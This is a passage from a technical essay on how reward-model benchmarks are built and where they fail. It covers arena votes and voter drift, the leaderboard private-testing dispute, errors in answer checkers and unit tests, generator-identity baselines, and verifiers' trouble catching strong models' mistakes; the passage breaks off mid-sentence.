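Having many voters limits the influence of any one person's taste. Peng and colleagues found some evidence that this helps in training. Among training sets of equal size, those with feedback from ten times as many users produced better reward models.

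Voters' standards can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied nearly 1.3 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. For fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise persisted when they followed the same voters over time and when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

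Preferences between the two responses were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Votes from different months therefore seem roughly comparable for a test like PPE, as long as it uses only the choice between two responses. Treating "both are bad" as an absolute label for a poor response would be risky, because the same response would get that label more often in a later month. Chen and colleagues estimated this drift from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise on a model's own pairs from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

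### Careless and dishonest votes

Nobody checks whether a voter has read the responses. People also have a reason to cheat, because a high rank is good publicity for a model's developer. Hiding the models' names makes cheating harder, but someone who recognizes a model's style can still vote for it every time.

Chiang and colleagues tested a way to detect unusual voters. For each vote, they calculate a number $p$ that is small when few earlier voters made the same choice between those two models. After $j$ votes, they compute

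$$M_j=-2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

and flag the voter if $M_j$ exceeds a threshold that honest voters would rarely reach. Suppose someone's first five votes all go to models that win only 10% of such battles. Then $M_5=-10\ln 0.1\approx 23.0$. With the stricter of the two settings they tried, the threshold after five votes is about 21.2, so the method would flag this person. It checks each voter at five randomly chosen moments in their first hundred votes, which makes it harder to cheat between checks.

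The researchers tested this method on 25 users they had identified by hand as abnormal, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one normal user. Most of the abnormal users it missed behaved normally some of the time. Someone who cheats deliberately but votes honestly in most battles would be harder to catch than these users.

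Votes cast at random do limited harm to a reward model test. If 2% of the votes in PPE were random, removing them would raise the best ensemble's score from 68.6% to about 69.0%. Votes that consistently favour one model do more harm, because they raise the score of any reward model that gives higher scores to that model's style. PPE limits this effect by weighting its 20 generators equally, so each appears in only a tenth of the battles.

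### Private tests and unequal sampling

The most detailed criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on data on two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

Their main complaint is that some large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The highest of several scores is usually high partly by luck. In Frick and colleagues' trial on the site, about 2,000 battles per model left a standard error of roughly five points in each model's arena score. With that much error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would look about ten points better than it is.

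Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The site had stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. In another experiment, increasing the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

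In a published reply, the operators, now called Arena, say that their policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could run them. By their calculation, choosing among 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. They also argue that the ArenaHard experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. They promised to mark retired models clearly and, when a provider has tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

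Some of this dispute is about definitions. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and objects to a figure of 8.8%, which leaves out open-weight models. But Singh and colleagues report open-weight models separately, and their two figures for open models add up to 38.6%. The disagreement about selective publication is more substantial. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena's first responses on social media did not address this. Arena's longer reply does, and its estimate of 11 points seems plausible for versions of equal quality. But even a small, temporary advantage can matter if it decides which model ranks first on the day of a release.

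Private testing doesn't make individual votes less accurate, so it doesn't directly damage PPE's labels. Unequal sampling would have let a few companies' models dominate the test if the researchers hadn't weighted the 50,000 battles. Weighting can't restore models that the site no longer shows or undo the effect of developers tuning their models to please arena voters. If most generators have learned the same crowd-pleasing style, a test built from their responses will contain fewer plain ones.

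### The cost of votes and the lack of control

Users supply the labels because they want free answers, and the operators pay to run the models or get access from the developers. If Frick and colleagues had hired people to judge 16,038 pairs as carefully as the Berkeley students did, at four minutes each, the work would have taken about 1,070 hours. At $85 an hour, the rate for Surge AI's annotators in Hu and colleagues' project, it would have cost about $91,000.

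In return, the builder gives up control over the labelling. They can't choose raters who know the subject, give them guidelines or ask why they preferred a response. If a vote looks strange, the builder can't tell whether the voter noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong button. Each pair also has only one vote, so PPE's own data do not show how often its labels are wrong.

A builder can get that information for a sample by paying raters to judge 500 of the pairs again, which would take about 33 hours at the same pace and cost about $2,800. Some of the disagreement would reflect differences in taste between paid raters and arena users, so it would help to ask the raters for reasons and count clear factual mistakes separately.

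Surge AI says it disagreed with 52% of 500 arena votes. The company sells expert labels, so it benefits if people distrust arena votes. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Chiang and colleagues' finding that experts disagreed with voters on 17% to 27% of battles. If no votes were ties, tossing a coin would produce about 50% disagreement, so Surge's sample or definition of disagreement probably differed from theirs.

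The low cost also makes it easy to replace old pairs. PPE's 20 generators all date from 2024 or earlier, but Frick and colleagues note that they can repeat the collection at any time to cover newer models. Larger sets of battles have appeared since, including one of 140,000 text battles that Liu (2026) analysed to measure how much style affects votes. Anyone building a test from such a set would still need to balance the generators and remove duplicates and personal data.

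## Labels from correctness checks

Arena voters don't have to run code, so they can prefer a program that crashes. When a task has a definite right answer, a test's builder can use software to check the responses instead. An answer-key checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A constraint checker tests whether a response follows an instruction in the prompt, such as avoiding the letter u.

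People have to write the questions, answer keys and tests only once. After that, marking a response from any generator takes a little computing time, so a builder can add a new generator on the day it comes out. Half of PPE, the test by Frick and colleagues, uses arena votes. The other half uses correctness checks and has 81,760 marked responses. Paying people $85 an hour to read those responses, at four minutes each, would take about 5,450 hours and cost about $463,000.

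### The correctness half of PPE

Frick and colleagues used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH, MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (instruction following). The first two are multiple-choice.

The benchmarks' own checks graded up to 320,000 responses from the four generators. After the 10% to 90% filter and a draw of up to 128 prompts per generator and benchmark, 2,555 prompts remained. Each has 32 responses and five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, for a total of 12,775 pairs. A question can count as more than one prompt if several generators answered it.

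The researchers had to adapt some of the checks before using them. A text comparison would reject 7/4 when the key has 1¾, so they converted MATH answers to symbolic form and used a solver to check whether the answers were equal to the key. Some of the programming instructions were ambiguous, so the researchers added the standard test cases to those prompts as examples. They marked the programs with MBPP-Plus's more extensive tests, which a program that only reproduced the examples would probably fail.

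The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the reward models and judges. The researchers gave the judges instructions from two benchmarks, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval.

| Reward model or judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 (ArenaHard instructions) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
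| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 (AlpacaEval instructions) | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |
| Always picks the longer response | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

The best mean, 69%, is low for questions with known answers. On GPQA, every method except the length rule scored between 53% and 63%. With about 512 prompts per benchmark, the standard error on GPQA is between one and two points, depending on how closely results on the same prompt agree, so most of the ranking is probably noise. A judge's score also depends partly on its instructions, since changing Claude's lowered its MATH score by 23 points.

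Frick and colleagues describe correctness labels as unbiased by style. Relying on that claim is risky for the programming pairs, because the longer response was right in only 31% of them. A rule that always picked the shorter response would score about 69%, slightly better than Athene and well above Claude. Every reward model in the comparison except OffsetBias scored lower than this rule. The labels may be good, but some reward models' scores could still come partly from favouring short programs. A builder should therefore report, for each subject, the scores from always picking the longer response and always picking the shorter one.

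The researchers also used the 32 marked responses to test best-of-N selection. They had each reward model pick from random samples of one to 32 responses and recorded how often the pick was right. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward was right 56.5% of the time at the best sample size for each benchmark, but 46.2% of the time with all 32 responses. Larger samples were more likely to include a wrong answer that the model overrated. Pairwise accuracy would not have shown this decline.

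Frick and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated each generator's right answers from its wrong ones. All 13 reward models and the length rule did worse on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Gemma-2-9b-it's, by about five points on average.

### Which labels in RewardBench 2 come from a check?

*RewardBench 2* (released in 2025 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) also measures accuracy instead of agreement with preferences, but software supplies the labels for only a small part of it. The last two columns give the scores at release for the highest-scoring judge and the highest-scoring trained reward model.

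| Domain | Questions | Source of the labels | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Checker functions | 55.3 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written criteria | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | The way the responses were produced | 86.7 | 95.4 |
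| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 77.2 | 76.7 |

Only the 160 questions with precise instructions are strictly verifiable, meaning anyone can run the same program and get the same label. The math questions have objective answers, but their prompts came from people's conversations and had no answer key, so the builders used the most common answer among the generators' responses as a provisional key. They then checked every question by hand, because several models can make the same mistake and software can extract the wrong part of an answer.

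For factuality, two language models judged each response separately, and the builders kept the label only if both agreed. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, about 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. But two judges trained on similar text may well mark the same false claims as true. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the figure rises to 5.6%. Each question needs four labels, so at that rate about a fifth of the questions would have at least one wrong label.

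For Focus, the builders did not check individual responses. They only verified by hand that altering the prompt produces off-topic ones. Safety labels depend on how GPT-4o applies the criteria, and the builders avoided areas where people disagree about what a model should do.

Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Suppose it gives red 2.0, green 1.7 and brown 0.9. These scores do well on the test because green beats brown by 0.8, while red and green differ by only 0.3. If green scored 1.0 instead, the order would still be correct, but the gap between red and green would be 1.0, larger than the 0.1 gap between green and brown.

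Precise instructions, the strictly verifiable domain, had some of the lowest scores. None of the trained reward models among the leaders at release scored above 45% on it. Guessing would score 25%, and a short program would score 100%. With 160 questions, the standard error is almost four points, so this domain can't distinguish most of these models. It still counts for a sixth of the average, like every other domain.

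### The 20-point drop

*RewardBench 2* reports that models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. The drop can't be attributed to the new responses alone, because almost everything else changed too. Most prompts are new, and factuality, precise instructions and ties are new domains. Most prompts also come with four responses instead of two, which halves the expected score from guessing.

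The change of format could explain most of the drop by itself. Take a reward model that ranks the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would beat all three wrong responses with probability

$$0.9^3=0.729.$$

The comparisons are not independent because they share the same right response. Extended to four responses, the Bradley-Terry formula converts odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the right response over each wrong one into a 9/(9+3), or 75%, probability of choosing the right response. Under either calculation, the score falls by 15 to 17 points even though the reward model's ability to judge a pair is unchanged.

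Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the first version. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the two tests were less closely related for other developers' models than for its builders' own, which could be a sign of such tuning. To isolate the effect of new responses, one would have to change only the generators and keep the prompts, format and labelling procedure the same, as Hong and colleagues did with their four test sets.

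### When the checker is wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checks used as rewards. They conclude that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, whereas unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. For mathematics, they report that at least 99% of the answers checkers accept are right (precision), and that checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of right answers (recall).

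In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, sampled responses from several models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples, including some from general science. The table gives the recall they measured for three widely used checkers on answers from one strong generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

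| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Verl mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. That helps, but whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. For example, a checker rejected 45° when the answer key gave the angle as π/4. Recall was also lower for stronger generators. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems that only those generators can solve, whose answers are often hard to compare.

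Gupta and Joshi's other prominent figure, that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of the answers. Two language models reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found that 199 were correct. Answers containing words were the most common cause of wrongful rejections, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

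The abstract of *TinyV* mistakenly presents the 38% as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, and roughly 9% of them were wrongly rejected. If nearly all the others were right, the checker's recall was about 90%, in line with the range that Huang and colleagues found. The two figures look very different mainly because one is a share of the right answers and the other is a share of the rejections.

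A builder should care more about the second figure, because the rejected answers become the "wrong" halves of the pairs. Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy and $R$ the checker's recall, and assume that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. The share of rejected answers that are actually right is

$$f=\frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R)+(1-p)}.$$

If a "wrong" response is actually right, the pair has two right responses and a perfect reward model has no reason to prefer either. It will agree with the label about half the time, so its expected score over all pairs is $1-f/2$. With a recall of 0.93, this gives:

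| Generator's accuracy | "Wrong" answers that are right | Expected score of a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 97% |
| 80% | 22% | 89% |
| 90% | 39% | 81% |
| 95% | 57% | 71% |

The same checker becomes much less useful as the generator improves, even if its recall stays constant, because fewer of the responses it rejects are actually wrong. Builders who see scores fall after switching to a stronger generator should rule out this cause before concluding that the new generator's mistakes are subtler.

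The 10% to 90% rule can increase the share of wrong labels in the test set. Suppose a generator solves a problem all 32 times but writes eight of the answers in a form that the checker rejects. The rule should remove this problem because it has no wrong responses. Instead, the problem appears to have 24 right and 8 wrong responses, so it stays in, and every pair from it is meaningless because both responses are correct. The rule does remove problems that the generator always solves in an accepted form, which concentrates the errors among those that remain.

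PPE is probably not badly affected. It uses a symbolic solver for MATH, where all three checkers in the study by Huang and colleagues had fairly high recall. Claude also scored 86% on these pairs. If many of the pairs were meaningless, Claude could only have scored that well by happening to prefer the answer forms that the checker accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested hybrid checks, in which a language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. On Skywork-OR1, the best one raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision stayed at 0.98 or above. Using a language model to check every answer is riskier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems, while a rule-based checker accepted none. A person can also review a random sample of rejections fairly quickly, since this only requires comparing final answers.

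This review may uncover errors in the answer key. The two models in *TinyV* found three questions whose stored answers were wrong. When a stored answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct responses and accepts any that repeat the mistake, so a reward model loses points for judging correctly.

Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that adding about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, reduced models' measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. In another study they cite, the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended set rejected. Only about half of these programs were found to be wrong on inspection, so stricter tests can also reject correct programs. PPE avoids some of the false acceptances by using MBPP-Plus, but a pair may still contain two correct programs, one of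 which failed an unreasonable test.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking a response against an answer key doesn't show whether its reasoning was sound. On a multiple-choice question, a generator can reason badly and still pick the right letter. Suppose a generator solves some four-option questions, guesses uniformly at random on the rest, and gets 40% right overall. It then solves 20% of the questions and guesses on the other 80%. A quarter of those guesses are right, so half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. With ten options and the same overall score, about one in six would be.

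Frick and colleagues set a 10% threshold partly to avoid such guesses, but it is too low to help much with GPQA's four-option questions. A generator that guesses afresh each time gets eight of 32 right on average, and a question answered this way would pass the filter about 97% of the time. A generator that always makes the same wrong guess would get none right, so the number of guessed questions that pass depends on how consistent the guesses are.

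If both responses in a pair are guesses with equally poor reasoning, a reward model that scores only the reasoning will be right half the time, though one that can identify the correct answer can still choose correctly. The low GPQA scores may therefore reflect both the difficulty of the science and the number of correct guesses, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

Whether a correct answer reached by luck should win is also debatable. Frick and colleagues assume that experts always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. I doubt a teacher would prefer a correct random guess to a careful solution with a slip in the last line, though someone who only needs the final number would. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a choice about the purpose of the reward. If the developer wants valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false acceptance.

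The difference between a correct answer and sound reasoning matters more when the scores are used in training. Best-of-N on a multiple-choice exam benefits from any cue that helps pick the right letter, but a policy rewarded for guesses with elaborate explanations will learn to write more of them. Questions that require a number or an expression make guessing harder, though two errors can still cancel out and produce the right answer. Labeling the reasoning requires readers, like those who checked the correct answers in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* for major errors, and the time they need removes much of the cost advantage of checking only the final answer.

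### Tasks that no check covers

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check against. Where a check exists, it may cover only one property of the response. For example, a script can confirm that an essay has exactly four paragraphs, but the essay may still be dull or untrue. *RewardBench 2* used model judges for factuality and safety because no simple program could check them.

Checkable tasks are also where reward models are least necessary, because a developer with a reliable check can train the policy on its results directly. A test built from these tasks is useful to the extent that reward models that judge mathematics well also judge advice or fiction well. PPE gives some reason to doubt this. OffsetBias had the third-highest mean on the correctness half but agreed with only about 59% of arena votes, roughly the same as always picking the longer response. Voters' own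 errors, especially on facts they did not check, may explain part of that gap.

Some researchers are trying to extend checks to harder tasks. Proof assistants such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, which would avoid the hours of expert grading that Hard2Verify needed. But Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

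For medicine and science questions, researchers can also break a good answer into a list of criteria and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. A better judge would reduce these errors, but not those caused by leaving something important off the list.

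## What difficulty is left when weak generators are excluded

A reward model can correctly rank many pairs of responses from different generators just by favouring the stronger generator's length, layout and tone, even if it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Favouring that style helps little in training, where all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy.

### The generator-identity baseline

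Suppose that in 60% of a test's pairs one generator is clearly stronger, and that the stronger generator wins 90% of these mismatched pairs. In the other 40%, the generators are equally strong and each wins half the time. Someone who knows only which models wrote the responses can pick the stronger generator in every mismatched pair and guess on the rest. Their accuracy is

$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.5=0.74.$$

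The generator-identity baseline is the accuracy reached by predicting each label only from which two models wrote the responses. On this test it is 74%, so a reward model that scores 80% is just six points above it. If that reward model is right on 90% of the mismatched pairs, which make up 60% of the test, they contribute 54 of its 80 points. The other 26 points come from the even pairs, which make up the remaining 40%, so its accuracy there is 26/40, or 65%.

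Another reward model might be right on 80% of the mismatched pairs and 75% of the even ones. It would score 78% overall and rank lower, even though it is ten percentage points more accurate on the pairs that most resemble those in training.

To calculate the baseline, a builder needs each generator's win rate against each of the others, and has to predict every label from other pairs of responses. If two equally good generators are compared only five times, one of them must win at least three, so predicting those five results from the same five results gives an average accuracy of 69% instead of 50%. The usual solution is to divide the response pairs into five parts and predict each part from the win rates in the other four.

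When a test has many generators that are seldom compared with each other, a Bradley-Terry fit like the arena leaderboard's is more practical. Always picking the response from the model with the higher strength gives the arena-vote version of the identity baseline, which doesn't use the text of the responses. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) replaces each model's single strength with strengths that depend on the prompt, also without using the text of the responses. Prompt-dependent strengths would probably give a higher baseline, because they can capture, for example, that one model is better at code and another at poetry.

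### Video benchmarks that identity alone can beat

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the five-part method to calculate the baseline for three benchmarks of human preferences between generated videos. It also tests nine reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Generators | Identity alone | VideoReward | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
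| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

VideoReward had the highest average on Li and colleagues' own benchmark, but it was less accurate than the identity baseline on all three older benchmarks. Two versions of UnifiedReward beat the baseline by more than six points on GenAI-Bench, and one of them matched it on VideoGen-RewardBench. On VBench-2.0, none of the nine reward models came within ten points of the baseline.

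The baselines are high because the generators differ so much. On VideoGen-RewardBench, EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8% of its comparisons and Kling 1.5 won 80.9%. A reward model that scores below the baseline may still be useful, since the baseline uses the generators' win records and the reward model doesn't have them. A higher score than the baseline may still depend partly on recognizing which generator made each video.

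The new benchmark shows more clearly what the reward models can judge. It has 8,000 pairs, each made by changing one thing about a video. In one set of pairs, the researchers cut the video into six segments and reordered them. In three others, they had a weaker generator make the video from the same prompt. They tested nine reward models and two general-purpose judges. PickScore was the best of the eleven at preferring the stronger generator's video, averaging 81.3%, but it scored 45.0% on the reordered videos, which is worse than guessing. VideoReward came eighth at preferring the stronger generator's video but first on the reordered videos, with 60.8%. People judged all of the sampled reordered pairs correctly.

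Real generators probably rarely scramble the order of events, so the low scores matter less than the change in ranking. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as one of the weaker-generator sets. A developer who chose a reward model by its GenAI-Bench score would in effect choose the one that best separates strong generators from weak ones.

A reward model's preferences for particular generators may also carry over from its training data. On VBench-2.0, VideoReward chose Kling and CogVideo more often than people did, and Sora and HunyuanVideo less often. Its training data included earlier videos from Kling and CogVideo but none from Sora or HunyuanVideo. CogVideo won 28.1% of its comparisons when people judged and 40.9% when VideoReward did. Li and colleagues calculate that, with only four generators, this pattern would occur by chance one time in eight.

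All of this evidence comes from video. A weak video generator leaves defects visible at a glance, so the generator's identity could well matter less when the responses are text.

### Recognising the writer of a text

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparable result for text. It examines a benchmark in which people choose the better of two written descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. Seven generators wrote the descriptions, and the two in each pair always came from different generators. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the generator 99.5% of the time.

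A rule that always picked the response from the generator with the higher win rate scored 64.8 on a measure close to percentage accuracy. The main seven-billion-parameter judges trained on the human choices scored between 66.5 and 67.2. Some of these judges were given the video, but this made no detectable difference. Length alone scored 56.1, making it a much weaker cue than the generator's identity.

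In 552 of the 1,625 pairs, the annotator chose the description from the generator that usually loses. The trained judges picked the usual winner's description in 63% to 80% of these pairs. Some of the human choices must have been mistakes, especially since each pair had only one annotator. But even if half were mistakes, a perfect judge would have picked the usual winner's description only 50% of the time. A judge not trained on the human choices picked it 64% of the time, so training on those choices can't be the only cause of this tendency.

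A builder can run a similar check before releasing a test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, trained classifiers to pick the preferred response from style alone, and none exceeded 65% accuracy. The paper concludes that reward models do not rely on superficial cues, and reports that the models' preferences persisted when the responses were paraphrased. The paraphrasing result supports this conclusion better, because 65% is well above guessing.

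*UNMASK* (2026) searched *RewardBench 2* for surface features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. On the questions about staying on topic, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected response. Headers were informative on the factual questions, and teacherly openings were informative on the mathematics questions. The search didn't involve a reward model, so it shows which cues are available but not which ones reward models use. Some cues are also legitimate. On the safety questions, every apologetic refusal was a preferred response, but refusing is often what the label is supposed to reward.

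### How strong generators' errors differ

Excluding weak generators makes a test harder, in part because it removes the identity cue and because strong generators' mistakes are harder to detect.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this. It used 15 language models, from Gemma-2-2B to GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers. Each verifier read a problem and a response, wrote out its reasoning, and declared the response correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. The study covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language. Each generator answered every problem 64 times, and each verifier judged a sample of responses from all 15 generators.

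Strong generators mostly fail on hard problems, so comparing all their wrong answers with a weak generator's would mix the effect of problem difficulty with that of generator strength. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They randomly chose one wrong response per problem from each generator, repeated this eight times and averaged the results.

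In all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors as the generators got stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong responses by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The share of correct responses that the verifiers accepted changed much less. It was mostly above 70% and rose somewhat with stronger generators.

These percentages translate directly into pairwise accuracy. Suppose a verifier gives accepted responses a score of 1 and rejected ones a score of 0, and ties count as half a success. If it accepts a share $t$ of correct responses and rejects a share $n$ of wrong ones, its accuracy on right-wrong pairs is

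$$tn+\tfrac12\big[t(1-n)+(1-t)n\big]=\frac{t+n}{2},$$

provided its two verdicts in a pair are independent. If a verifier accepts 95% of correct responses, its pairwise accuracy is about 82% when it catches 68% of errors and 56% when it catches 17%. A reward model with finer scores has fewer ties and could do better, so the results may not carry over exactly to such models.

To find out why detection fell, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface-level errors in 98,782 wrong responses. It checked whether a response contradicted itself, made a basic arithmetic or factual mistake, or gave no final answer. These errors became less frequent as the generators got stronger. In the researchers' examples, a strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. No later line looks wrong, so a verifier has to notice the missing case to find the mistake.

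Faulty answer keys could create a similar pattern, because some of a strong generator's "wrong" answers would be correct ones that the key rejects. They are unlikely to explain much of it here. To explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be correct. The researchers also used other programs and two language models to recheck mathematics answers that their main program had rejected.

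Two verifiers that reason at length before answering, both versions of Qwen3, also caught fewer errors from stronger generators. Unlike the others, they got better at catching errors as problems became easier. For the ordinary verifiers, problem difficulty mainly affected whether they recognised correct responses. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct responses when their own solutions were wrong. When GPT-4o rejected correct responses to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained this kind of mistake.

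A verifier that judges responses by whether they match its own answer can be less than 50% accurate. On the hardest reasoning questions, which have only a few answer options, a verifier that chooses the wrong option rejects every correct response and accepts wrong ones with the same answer.

Strong generators also make verifiers look more alike. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers, and measured how much each raised the share of correct answers. The difference between the two verifiers shrank as the generator got stronger, because both missed most of the stronger generators' errors. With the strongest generator, neither raised the share by more than about ten points. A test built from weak generators can therefore show a large gap between two reward models that would perform almost equally well on a strong policy's responses.

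### When the verifier shares the mistake

Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern in their olympiad solutions, using three frontier models as both generators and verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct, and its errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch overall, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. So a generator's success rate is only a rough guide to how subtle its mistakes are.

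Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. It also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was worst at catching Gemini's errors rather than its own.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in all six open models it tested. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then judged the answers. When they checked their own work, they accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong answers. That could just mean that the models approve almost everything, so the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing each generator's errors were.

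All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

The bias seems to come more from shared mistakes than from a preference for familiar phrasing. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues found that wrong answers were accepted considerably more often on questions about medical images, which depend on fine visual details, than on general image questions. The bias may be smaller for text.

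If reward models have the same weakness, the hardest responses for a reward model to judge could come from its own base model, even if other generators in the pool are stronger. This matters to a developer who builds the reward model and the policy from one base model. A test set containing only responses from other companies' best models could miss the errors that the reward model and the policy share, while samples from the policy would include them.

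### Outliers in machine translation

Machine translation researchers met a similar problem. They judge an automatic metric by how closely the scores it gives translation systems correlate with human ratings. At the field's main annual competition in 2019, the correlations were high across all the systems, but for several language pairs they fell sharply when only the best few systems were included.

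Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed how much one or two very bad systems can affect such a correlation. For English to German, they removed two of the 22 systems.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 could detect a terrible system but not rank the others at all. BLEU, long the standard, had looked almost as good as the best metrics.

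Their method of finding outliers would also work for a pool of generators. It uses the median instead of the mean, because an outlier can distort the mean. If $s$ is a system's human rating, its robust score is

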